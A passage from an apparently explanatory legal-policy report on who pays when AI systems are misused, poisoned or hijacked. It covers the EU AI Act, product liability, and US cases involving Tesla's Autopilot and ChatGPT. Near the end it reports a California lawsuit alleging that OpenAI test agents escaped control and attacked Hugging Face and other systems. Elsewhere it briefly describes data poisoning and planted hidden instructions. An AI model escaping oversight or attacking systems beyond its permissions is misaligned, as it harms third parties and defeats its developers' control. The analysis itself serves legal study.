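An owner has little reason to be careful if nobody can find out that the agent was theirs. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim sees what the agent did and the company hosting the model sees which account was using it, but neither can connect the two alone. Investigators can connect them, but each incident takes a separate inquiry across several organisations.

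Suppose the owner can prevent $4,000 of harm to other people by training its staff, which costs $2,000, and has to compensate those people whenever they can identify the owner. If they can do so in 40% of cases, the training saves the owner only $1,600 on average, so the owner has no financial reason to provide it. The training would save the owner more than it costs only if the chance of being identified exceeded 50%.

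The hosting company can probably identify the session involved most easily, because it already keeps logs and could search them for the planted markers Chocron and colleagues propose. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, distinctive phrases that reached the model identified the right session every time.

Markers that combine topics and tones are less exact. In one test they matched 96.4% of the marked conversations but also 1.5% of unmarked ones. At that rate, if 10,000 innocent conversations were under way, about 150 would match. Chocron and colleagues therefore want the company to review matches before acting on them.

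An agent that runs entirely on its operator's own computers leaves no log with an outside company. Agents can also start other agents, and *No One to Blame* observes that such a chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. In these cases, the websites and services that agents contact have to protect themselves, for example by limiting how many requests an unidentified visitor can make. They may be the only parties who can act in time, even if they are not the least-cost avoiders.

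### Would responsible developers make owners careless?

If the developer had to pay for every loss, an owner in the first example would gain nothing from training its staff, so its expected misuse loss would stay at $5,000 a year instead of falling to $1,000. Across all 1,000 owners, $2 million of training would have prevented $4 million in losses. The developer would presumably raise its prices to cover the payments, so careful owners would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

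Owners who are compensated for misuse still have reason to prevent it, because compensation seldom covers everything and they may still lose customers and working time when their staff misuse a system. The developer could also offer a discount to owners who train their staff, as insurers do for customers with burglar alarms. A developer that has to pay for misuse also has a strong reason to design the product to make misuse less likely. For example, a built-in question about how patients were selected would protect every owner of the blood-test model, including those who never read the manual.

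Conversely, if owners had to pay for everything, the developer would save $200,000 by skipping the data check, while the owners would lose $750,000.

One compromise is to split every loss by a fixed percentage. The developer would then have a financial reason to do the data check only if it bore more than about 27% of the poisoning losses, and the owner would have one to train its staff only if it bore more than half of the misuse losses. It is simpler to make the developer responsible for poisoning that a reasonable check would have caught and the owner responsible for misuse by its staff, with exceptions when the design encouraged the misuse.

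Colorado has taken a more flexible approach. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, the state's 2026 law divides fault between developers and owners according to how much each was to blame. That gives both a reason to be careful, but working out what each did is difficult in a long supply chain.

*Governing AI Agents* proposes considering both who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The two criteria can conflict. A rich developer may be able to compensate the job applicants even if it had no practical way to stop the telephone company from rejecting them. Making the developer pay would help the applicants but give the telephone company no reason to behave better.

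Much of the disagreement is about how far an owner's care can reduce the risk. In the cover-letter case, a careful owner could have prevented the harm completely. But when a planted email deceives an agent that its owner has restricted sensibly, there may be little more the owner could have done.

### Contracts that pass on duties

Developers and owners often settle these questions by contract, but they rarely have equal bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically offer customers, or at least the smaller ones, non-negotiable standard terms. The providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and they disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. Customers may have no AI expertise and no access to the model.

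Cobbe and colleagues made a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. A customer that used a system for an unintended purpose could become responsible for training and testing requirements it could not meet. They feared that such customers would pretend to comply.

Standard terms have a reasonable defence. A developer with 1,000 customers can't negotiate with each one or monitor what they all do, and trying would raise its prices. Some terms also give the duty to the right party. For example, the telephone company could have complied at no cost with a ban on using the classifier for recruitment, by not running it on the cover letters.

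An owner might also sensibly accept more risk for a lower price, but only if it knows how large the risk is. The owners in the example cannot learn that their risk of poisoning is 2%. A contract term requiring them to verify the training data would make them bear the loss without making anyone do the check.

A large bank might be able to refuse that term and insist that the developer check the data. Small owners using the same model would then benefit too, even though they signed the standard contract.

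## European law: foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity and defective products

A large bank may be able to bargain for a safer model, but a job applicant has no contract with the developer or the owner. European Union law still protects the applicant by giving both companies duties. The AI Act is mainly preventive and covers misuse and attacks by outsiders in different articles. A separate directive on defective products helps people injured by a product get compensation.

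Most of the AI Act duties described here apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive tasks, such as filtering job applications, and systems that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Whose purpose counts

Under Article 3, as published by the European Commission, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and the evidence for it includes sales material and promotional statements as well as the manual. If the software company promised in its brochure to reveal "what people are really like from how they write", a regulator could argue that judging job applicants was part of the intended purpose, even if the manual ruled that use out.

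Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, an office agent might forward every incoming document, including cover letters, to the classifier, even though nobody decided that it should.

The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this definition depends on an intended purpose but doesn't explain whose intention counts. However, the definition of intended purpose specifies that it is the provider's.

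The word "reasonably" is more open to criticism, because the definition doesn't specify how common a misuse has to be or how much a developer has to find out about its customers. After an incident, almost any misuse looks foreseeable. A fixed list of misuses would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and developers could ignore whatever it left out. The best evidence of what a developer should have foreseen will probably be the information it already had, such as support requests, complaints and reports about similar products.

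*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose and legal level of risk of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to identify.

### Planning for misuse

Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. For the model that checks blood tests at a specialist clinic, the developer would have to:

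1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, such as false alarms among the clinic's patients.
2. Evaluate the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer running the model on healthy staff.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data about the system in use.
4. Adopt suitable measures, which can include changes to the design, other controls, and information or training for owners.

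Designing the system to ask how the patients were selected would help guard against the employer's mistake. Article 15 also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, but the employer couldn't tell from a figure measured at the clinic that only 15% of the alarms it received would be right.

Article 9 leaves some doubt about whether a developer must reduce the risks of misuse or only evaluate them. Paragraph 2 links the measures to risks from the intended use, but paragraph 5 requires the developer to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which includes foreseeable misuse. The broader reading makes more sense, since evaluating a risk without reducing it would have little point.

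Even on that reading, the duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it doesn't make the developer responsible for an employer who would ignore any warning. The testing rules concern how well the system performs its intended purpose, so although the developer of the blood-test model has to consider healthy employees, Article 9 doesn't expressly require a trial on them.

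The larger gap is that Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. The telephone company's classifier isn't high-risk while it sorts customers' messages. Article 9 therefore doesn't require the software company to consider whether a customer might use the classifier to reject job applicants, although that misuse is easy to foresee.

Article 4 of the AI Act does cover ordinary systems. It requires developers and owners to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account the people on whom they will use the system. A short course might stop a careless head of personnel from misusing one. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, partly because lawmakers thought the old rule was too burdensome for small firms.

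### Protection against outsiders

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, but the general duty should cover it because hidden instructions can alter a system's output.

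The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is close to this report's definition of an outsider. A subscriber who persuades a chatbot to ignore its restrictions has permission to use it, so this fits better under foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Tay's users would be harder to classify, because they had permission to chat but not to train the model. Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that keep learning after release, but it covers biased outputs that are fed back in as inputs, which isn't quite what happened to Tay.

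*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Article 15 requires security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no numerical threshold. In Gray Swan's coding tests, the same model stopped most attacks by one version of an automated attacker but few by the next version. A regulator would have to decide which attacker a responsible developer should have prepared for.

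Article 15 wouldn't help the city's purchasing office, because comparing builders' bids isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. The developer of the city's tool therefore has no duty under this article to make it resist the contractor's white text. The city would have to demand that protection in its contract.

A high-risk system can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If the system falls under that law and meets its essential cybersecurity requirements, it counts as meeting those of Article 15 as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This saves the developer a second assessment, but someone needs to check that the declaration covers poisoned training data, which a company used to securing ordinary software might overlook.

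### When an owner becomes the provider

Owners of high-risk systems must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, a copy of the Act's text. An employer who ran the blood-test model on healthy staff would break this rule if the instructions limited the model to patients referred to a clinic. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This might expose the mistake, since a worker could ask what the model was designed for.

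The telephone company, by contrast, bought a system that wasn't high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its legal provider. The telephone company would therefore take on the duties of Articles 9 and 15, among others, for a classifier it didn't build. The software company would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

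This rule puts the duty on the company that chose the new purpose and could most easily have avoided it. But the telephone company can't easily document the training of a model it bought, a problem Cobbe and colleagues foresaw when the Act was still a proposal. The Omnibus specifies the help that the original developer must give, including technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a developer that withholds this help.

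The developer escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Adding that statement to a manual is easy, so many developers will probably do it. It may deter some owners, but those who convert the system anyway will be fully responsible for it without having a right to the information they need.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* applies the rule to a hypothetical company where someone starts using Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen CVs, even though Microsoft forbids this use. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

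Article 25 sets no minimum amount of use. A department that adopts Copilot for all its hiring has clearly given the tool a new purpose. It is less clear that one recruiter who pastes in three CVs has done so, especially since the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider intended. Until a court or regulator settles the question, an employer's safest course is to tell recruiters which tools they may use and check that they comply.

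### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy | February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
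| Ban on nudification tools | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 15, 25 and 26 for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. A developer that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission can also limit some duties for products already covered by safety laws that give equal protection.

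### The ban on nudification tools

In the same Omnibus, lawmakers banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. They set separate tests for developers and owners.

A developer may not sell or supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers a system built for something else, such as a general image editor, if all of these conditions hold:

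- Its design or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable outcome that people can reproduce.
- Nobody has to make a significant technical modification to get that outcome.
- The developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

The Omnibus's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, mention safeguards such as refusal training, filters and cleaning the training data. The developer has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around these safeguards. If a user obtains a nude picture by rewording a refused request, the developer should have expected that weakness. If somebody instead retrains a downloaded model on thousands of pornographic images, the developer can argue that this was a significant modification.

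An owner breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so an owner who produces such an image by accident doesn't break it. An advertising agency that retouches photographs with a badly protected image editor doesn't break it either, even if the editor's developer does.

This is unusually direct regulation of a product that people misuse. Articles 9 and 15 mostly require developers to follow a process and take suitable precautions, whereas here a developer can't lawfully put the system on the market without adequate safeguards. The stricter approach is reasonable because honest users lose very little when a system refuses these requests, but would lose much more if it refused to write emails.

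Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in a picture has consented. The recitals address this by expecting a developer whose product is meant for intimate images to distribute it in a way that collects reliable proof of consent, so that the check takes place in the service around the model rather than in the model itself.

The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts, which probably excludes many of the bikini images in the Grok episode. It also doesn't apply to most private individuals, because the Act's duties for owners exclude people using AI for purely personal activities, according to a marked-up copy of the law, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate is therefore dealt with under criminal law, but the ban does cover the developer of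 the app he used.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

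These gaps matter more for small nudification apps, which national authorities will usually have to find and stop, than for a chatbot inside a very large social network, where the Omnibus gives the Commission power to enforce the Act.

### Compensation for defective software

Product liability law can compensate people who are harmed, which fines don't do. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software developers as manufacturers, and its recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, expressly include providers of AI systems. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

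The directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person will therefore sue under a particular country's law.

The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, describes two rules that make this easier. An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use counts in the claimant's favour. If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage.

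Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage. The applicants the telephone company rejected lost the chance of a job, so discrimination or data-protection law would help them more.

### One model, two injuries

Misuse or poisoning of the blood-test model could injure someone, but the two lead to different legal results. Suppose the model went on sale after the high-risk rules began to apply to medical products.

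In the poisoning case, an outsider adds false records to a public collection of test results that the developer uses for training. The trained model then never flags a sample from one brand of laboratory equipment. A clinic uses the model as instructed, and a patient's disease goes untreated.

In the misuse case, an employer runs an unpoisoned copy on its healthy employees, against the instructions. One of them gets a false alarm, and the company's doctor starts a harmful treatment without ordering the second test.

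| | Poisoned model at the clinic | Sound model used on employees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Appropriate measures against data poisoning (Article 15) | Planning for foreseeable misuse (Article 9) |
| Owner's conduct | The clinic followed the instructions | The employer broke them (Article 26) |
| Hardest thing for the injured person to show | That somebody poisoned the model and this caused the harm | That a model working as designed was defective |
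| Most promising claim | Against the developer, for a defective product | Against the employer or its doctor, for carelessness |

The poisoning doesn't automatically put the developer in breach of Article 15, because that article requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones. A regulator would ask whether the developer had recorded where its data came from, filtered it and tested the model for triggers. Whoever poisoned the data has no duties under the AI Act, so punishing that person is a matter for criminal law.

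Unlike the telephone company, the employer doesn't become the legal provider. The rule about changing a system's purpose covers only systems that weren't already high-risk, and the blood-test model was. Another part of Article 25 covers substantial modifications to high-risk systems, but the employer didn't modify the software. Its misuse therefore only breaches the instructions, even though both owners used a model on the wrong people.

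For the patient, proving what caused the harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. The sound model already missed 10% of people with the disease. Let m₀ be the share of ill people that the model misses without the poison, and m₁ the share it misses with it. If the poison only adds misses, then among those missed:

share of misses due to the poison = (m₁ − m₀) / m₁

The poisoned model misses everyone whose sample came from the affected brand, so the poison caused 90% of those misses. A court could easily find that it probably caused this patient's harm. If the outsider had instead degraded the model slightly, so that it missed 15% of all ill people, the poison would have caused only a third of the misses. Each missed patient would probably have trouble proving that the poison caused their harm, although it had harmed many of them.

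These figures exist only if somebody discovers the poison. A court must ease the patient's burden of proof if proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect, or its role in the harm, was likely. This could well apply here, because the patient has neither the training data nor the weights, and the model does well in ordinary tests. The developer chose the data and could have kept records of where it came from, while the patient had no way to obtain them. That is a reason to ease the burden even if, as a developer could object, it makes a complicated product easier to blame than a simple one. But the court decides whether the conditions are met, so the patient can't count on this help before suing.

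The employee faces a different problem, because the false alarm came from an error rate that the developer had measured and published. To hold the developer liable, the employee would need to argue that the product's design or warnings made it unsafe, for instance because it showed the same red alarm regardless of who the patients were. That argument would be stronger if the developer had known that employers were buying the model.

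Under the 1985 directive, which still governs older products, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because a third party also helped cause the damage, but it may be reduced if the injured person was at fault. The poisoner is a third party in the patient's case, as is the employer in the employee's. If a court applying that rule found the model defective in both cases, the developer would owe each victim full compensation. The difference between misuse and abuse would then affect only whether the model was defective.

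The developer might not have to bear the whole cost. Under the 2024 directive, a company that has compensated someone can seek money from other companies liable for the same damage, as far as national law allows. In the poisoning case, those companies could include a commercial supplier that sold the developer a defective dataset containing the false records. If an anonymous volunteer had uploaded the records instead, that person would be much harder to find.

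## American law: misuse as a defence and crimes by third parties

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. If the poisoned blood-test model injured an American patient, the patient would rely mostly on state law, much of which judges have developed case by case. American courts have one rule for buyers who misuse a product and another for criminals who take advantage of someone else's carelessness. Both rules are much older than AI and depend on what the defendant should have foreseen.

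### When misuse defeats a claim

A manufacturer can answer a product claim by arguing that somebody misused the product. Broadly, the court then takes four steps:

1. It asks whether the manufacturer intended the use or should reasonably have foreseen it. If neither is true, the claim usually fails.
2. It asks whether the product was defective for that use.
3. It asks whether the defect was a substantial cause of the injury.
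4. It divides the fault between the manufacturer and whoever misused the product.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes two tests that Florida's courts use for the second step. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Neither test makes the manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident, because almost any product can injure someone who misuses it.

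The last step is simple arithmetic in states where each party pays only for its own share:

manufacturer pays = manufacturer's share of the fault × total loss

If the injured person was partly to blame, courts reduce the damages by that person's share of the blame. In most states, a person who bears well over half the blame gets nothing.

The employee who got a false alarm from the blood-test model would not have this problem, because the employer misused the model. But American employees usually can't sue their employers over injuries at work, since workers' compensation replaces most such lawsuits. The employee would therefore have more reason to sue the developer, who would try to put as much of the fault as possible on the employer.

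### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend.

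After settling with McGee, the boyfriend and a representative of her estate sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and should have monitored their attention better. The car measured attention by the pressure of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds, so a delay in warning about missing hands could not have mattered. The plaintiffs replied that this showed the flaw in the method, since McGee had a hand on the wheel but was not watching the road.

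Tesla also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had accepted a notice about staying attentive, and he admitted he was responsible for driving safely. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless sent the case to a jury. She noted that McGee had also expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that one injury can have several causes. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. One of Tesla's experts had admitted that the company could have confined the system to suitable roads but chose not to.

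In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, which implies a total of nearly $130 million. Tesla would have owed the full total under the European rule that a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes.

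The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and do not depend on the victim's losses. The $243 million usually reported includes this sum, so it is a poor guide to what a manufacturer pays for a third of the fault.

It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders, because a driver suing Tesla with the same split of fault would have collected nothing in most states. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. The school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

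Tesla also won a 2023 trial in Los Angeles over a crash on a city street. Fortune (2023) quotes a critic who said that Tesla warned people not to use Autopilot on such streets but chose to allow this "foreseeable misuse", which it could easily have prevented. The Florida plaintiffs later persuaded a jury with much the same argument.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

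In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups point out that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made it. They argue that few cars in 2019 restricted where people could use driver assistance or monitored the driver with a camera, so ordinary consumers would not have expected either feature. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane could also have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards and cause other crashes.

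They add that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. That may well be true of automatic braking, but it is less convincing about where drivers could use Autopilot, because General Motors already confined its own system to suitable roads. Tesla answers that the comparison is unfair because General Motors' system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Judge Bloom acknowledged that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone. But if he had been unable to turn Autopilot on there, he could not have relied on it to stop the car.

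The punitive damages are probably easier to attack than the division of fault. Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $127 million, and that the US Constitution caps them at the amount of those damages, or about $42 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, apply the three-times cap.

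### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Misuse is much harder to define for a chatbot that will discuss almost anything than for a driver-assistance system, which has a fairly clear purpose.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, it was his misuse of the system.

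In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI denied liability, citing "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which require teenagers to have a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid users to bypass protective measures or to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

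The terms may help show that Raine violated the conditions of use. But they also make it difficult to call his use unforeseeable, because a company that forbids a use has evidently anticipated it. The family's lawyer says ChatGPT gave Raine "months of encouragement". If a jury agrees, it could find that the product drew him further into the use that OpenAI now calls misuse.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. According to ThePrint, the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. A jury would have to weigh those referrals against everything else ChatGPT told him.

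The court rulings in the ChatGPT cases have been mostly about procedure. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raine family sued, coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but doesn't decide whether misuse is a valid defence.

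In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The question was whether related state court proceedings would resolve all the same claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### When somebody else commits the crime

A careless defendant can also argue that another person's crime broke the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. Suppose a garage repairs a customer's brakes badly, the car breaks down, and a mugger attacks the customer while she waits for help. The garage is probably not liable for the mugging, because brake repairs aren't meant to prevent muggings. A hotel that leaves a bedroom lock broken is more likely to be liable if a burglar comes in, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out.

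American courts ask whether a third party's crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If it was, the crime usually doesn't excuse the defendant.

The criminal can be an outsider or a user. A swindler who defrauds someone through a paid chatbot account is misusing the product, but if the victim sues the developer, the dispute will mostly be about third-party crime. The rule on misuse by buyers was mainly for cases where someone misused a product and got hurt, or accidentally hurt someone else.

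OpenAI faces this kind of case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

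The outcome may depend on what the gunman's messages would have revealed to a reasonable developer. A few questions about a campus would reveal very little, but a detailed plan laid out over several weeks would reveal much more, especially to a company that monitors accounts for other misuse.

A developer that has been warned will find it much harder to plead ignorance. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. This was an emergency order, not a finding of liability, and it required little of the company because OpenAI had already closed the account.

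### Poisoned and hijacked systems

None of these cases involves an outsider who poisoned or hijacked an AI system. Older cases about stolen data and hacked cars give some idea of how a court might treat such a case.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (Pennsylvania Supreme Court, 2018), thieves had taken personal data about some 62,000 employees from a medical centre's computers and used some of it to file false tax returns. The medical centre argued that it was not responsible for the thieves' crime, but theft was the danger that the missing security should have guarded against. The court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and let the employees' claim proceed.

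The same reasoning would help the patient whose disease the poisoned blood-test model missed. Developers filter training data partly to keep out deliberately corrupted material, so a developer that did no filtering could hardly argue that the poisoner's crime was unforeseeable. But the patient would still have to show that reasonable checks would probably have caught the poison, which is difficult when an attack may need only a few hundred documents.

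Another obstacle is proving a loss. After two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015, owners of similar vehicles that had not been hacked sued the manufacturer, saying that they had overpaid for cars with a security flaw. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because they had not produced evidence that they had overpaid. An owner who learns that strangers could hijack its AI agent may likewise have no claim until somebody does, or until it can prove some other loss.

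The city whose model read the contractor's white text lost only money. Many American courts leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law, so the city might have to rely on whatever the developer had promised it.

States differ on whether a careless company can reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal it should have stopped, and this could matter more than anything else. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to an anonymous poisoner and 20% to the developer. If the developer owes only its own share, the patient gets $200,000, because nobody can find the poisoner. In a state that doesn't allow the reduction, the developer owes the full $1 million.

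Developers' own publications could become evidence against them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rates at which planted instructions fool their models, so neither could easily claim not to have foreseen such an attack. The same figures also give owners notice of the risk, so owners who connect a model to confidential files anyway may bear more of the fault. However, if publishing a failure rate costs a company more in court than selling an untested product would, other companies will have a reason not to test.

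### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. No malicious customer or outside attacker was to blame, so the state based its case on how OpenAI had tested its agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

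The dates of those 80 incidents will matter, because an escape in May would be good evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July, and one in September would not. It is also unclear when OpenAI first knew about the attack. Chocron and colleagues wrote that OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its evaluation, but according to the state, the company said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. Both could be true if staff saw something odd but didn't understand it.

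California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading people about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. It has not brought a product claim. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes both the safety claims and the danger to the public as parts of the case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation.

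A nuisance claim suits these facts because the state doesn't have to identify a buyer or show that a finished product was defective. But courts more often apply the doctrine to problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads, and OpenAI may object that a two-and-a-half-day attack is different in kind. The state answers that the danger continues, and says OpenAI's agents have also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and the company's own internal systems.

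California wants penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. Neither would compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim.

### Blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would stop OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents acted by themselves. However, the law may not apply here, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff in this case is the state.

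AB 316 only prevents companies from blaming the AI itself, and it leaves other defences in place. A developer can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law would therefore still allow Tesla's argument about McGee and OpenAI's plea of misuse in the Raine case. A developer could also still blame an outsider who had planted instructions.

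A broader bill before Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. People could sue a developer for defective design or inadequate warnings, among other things. An owner who substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it could take on a developer's liability.

The telephone company might be liable under that last provision, although its lawyers could argue that the head of personnel was careless and had not misused the classifier intentionally. The bill is still a proposal. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

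### How much should developers pay?

People who favour wide liability say that companies take more care when mistakes cost them money. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes this argument about companies that use AI to deal with the public. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he observes that a company would be liable for errors in summaries written by people it hired. If it could avoid that liability by using a machine, it would have a reason to replace careful employees with less reliable software.

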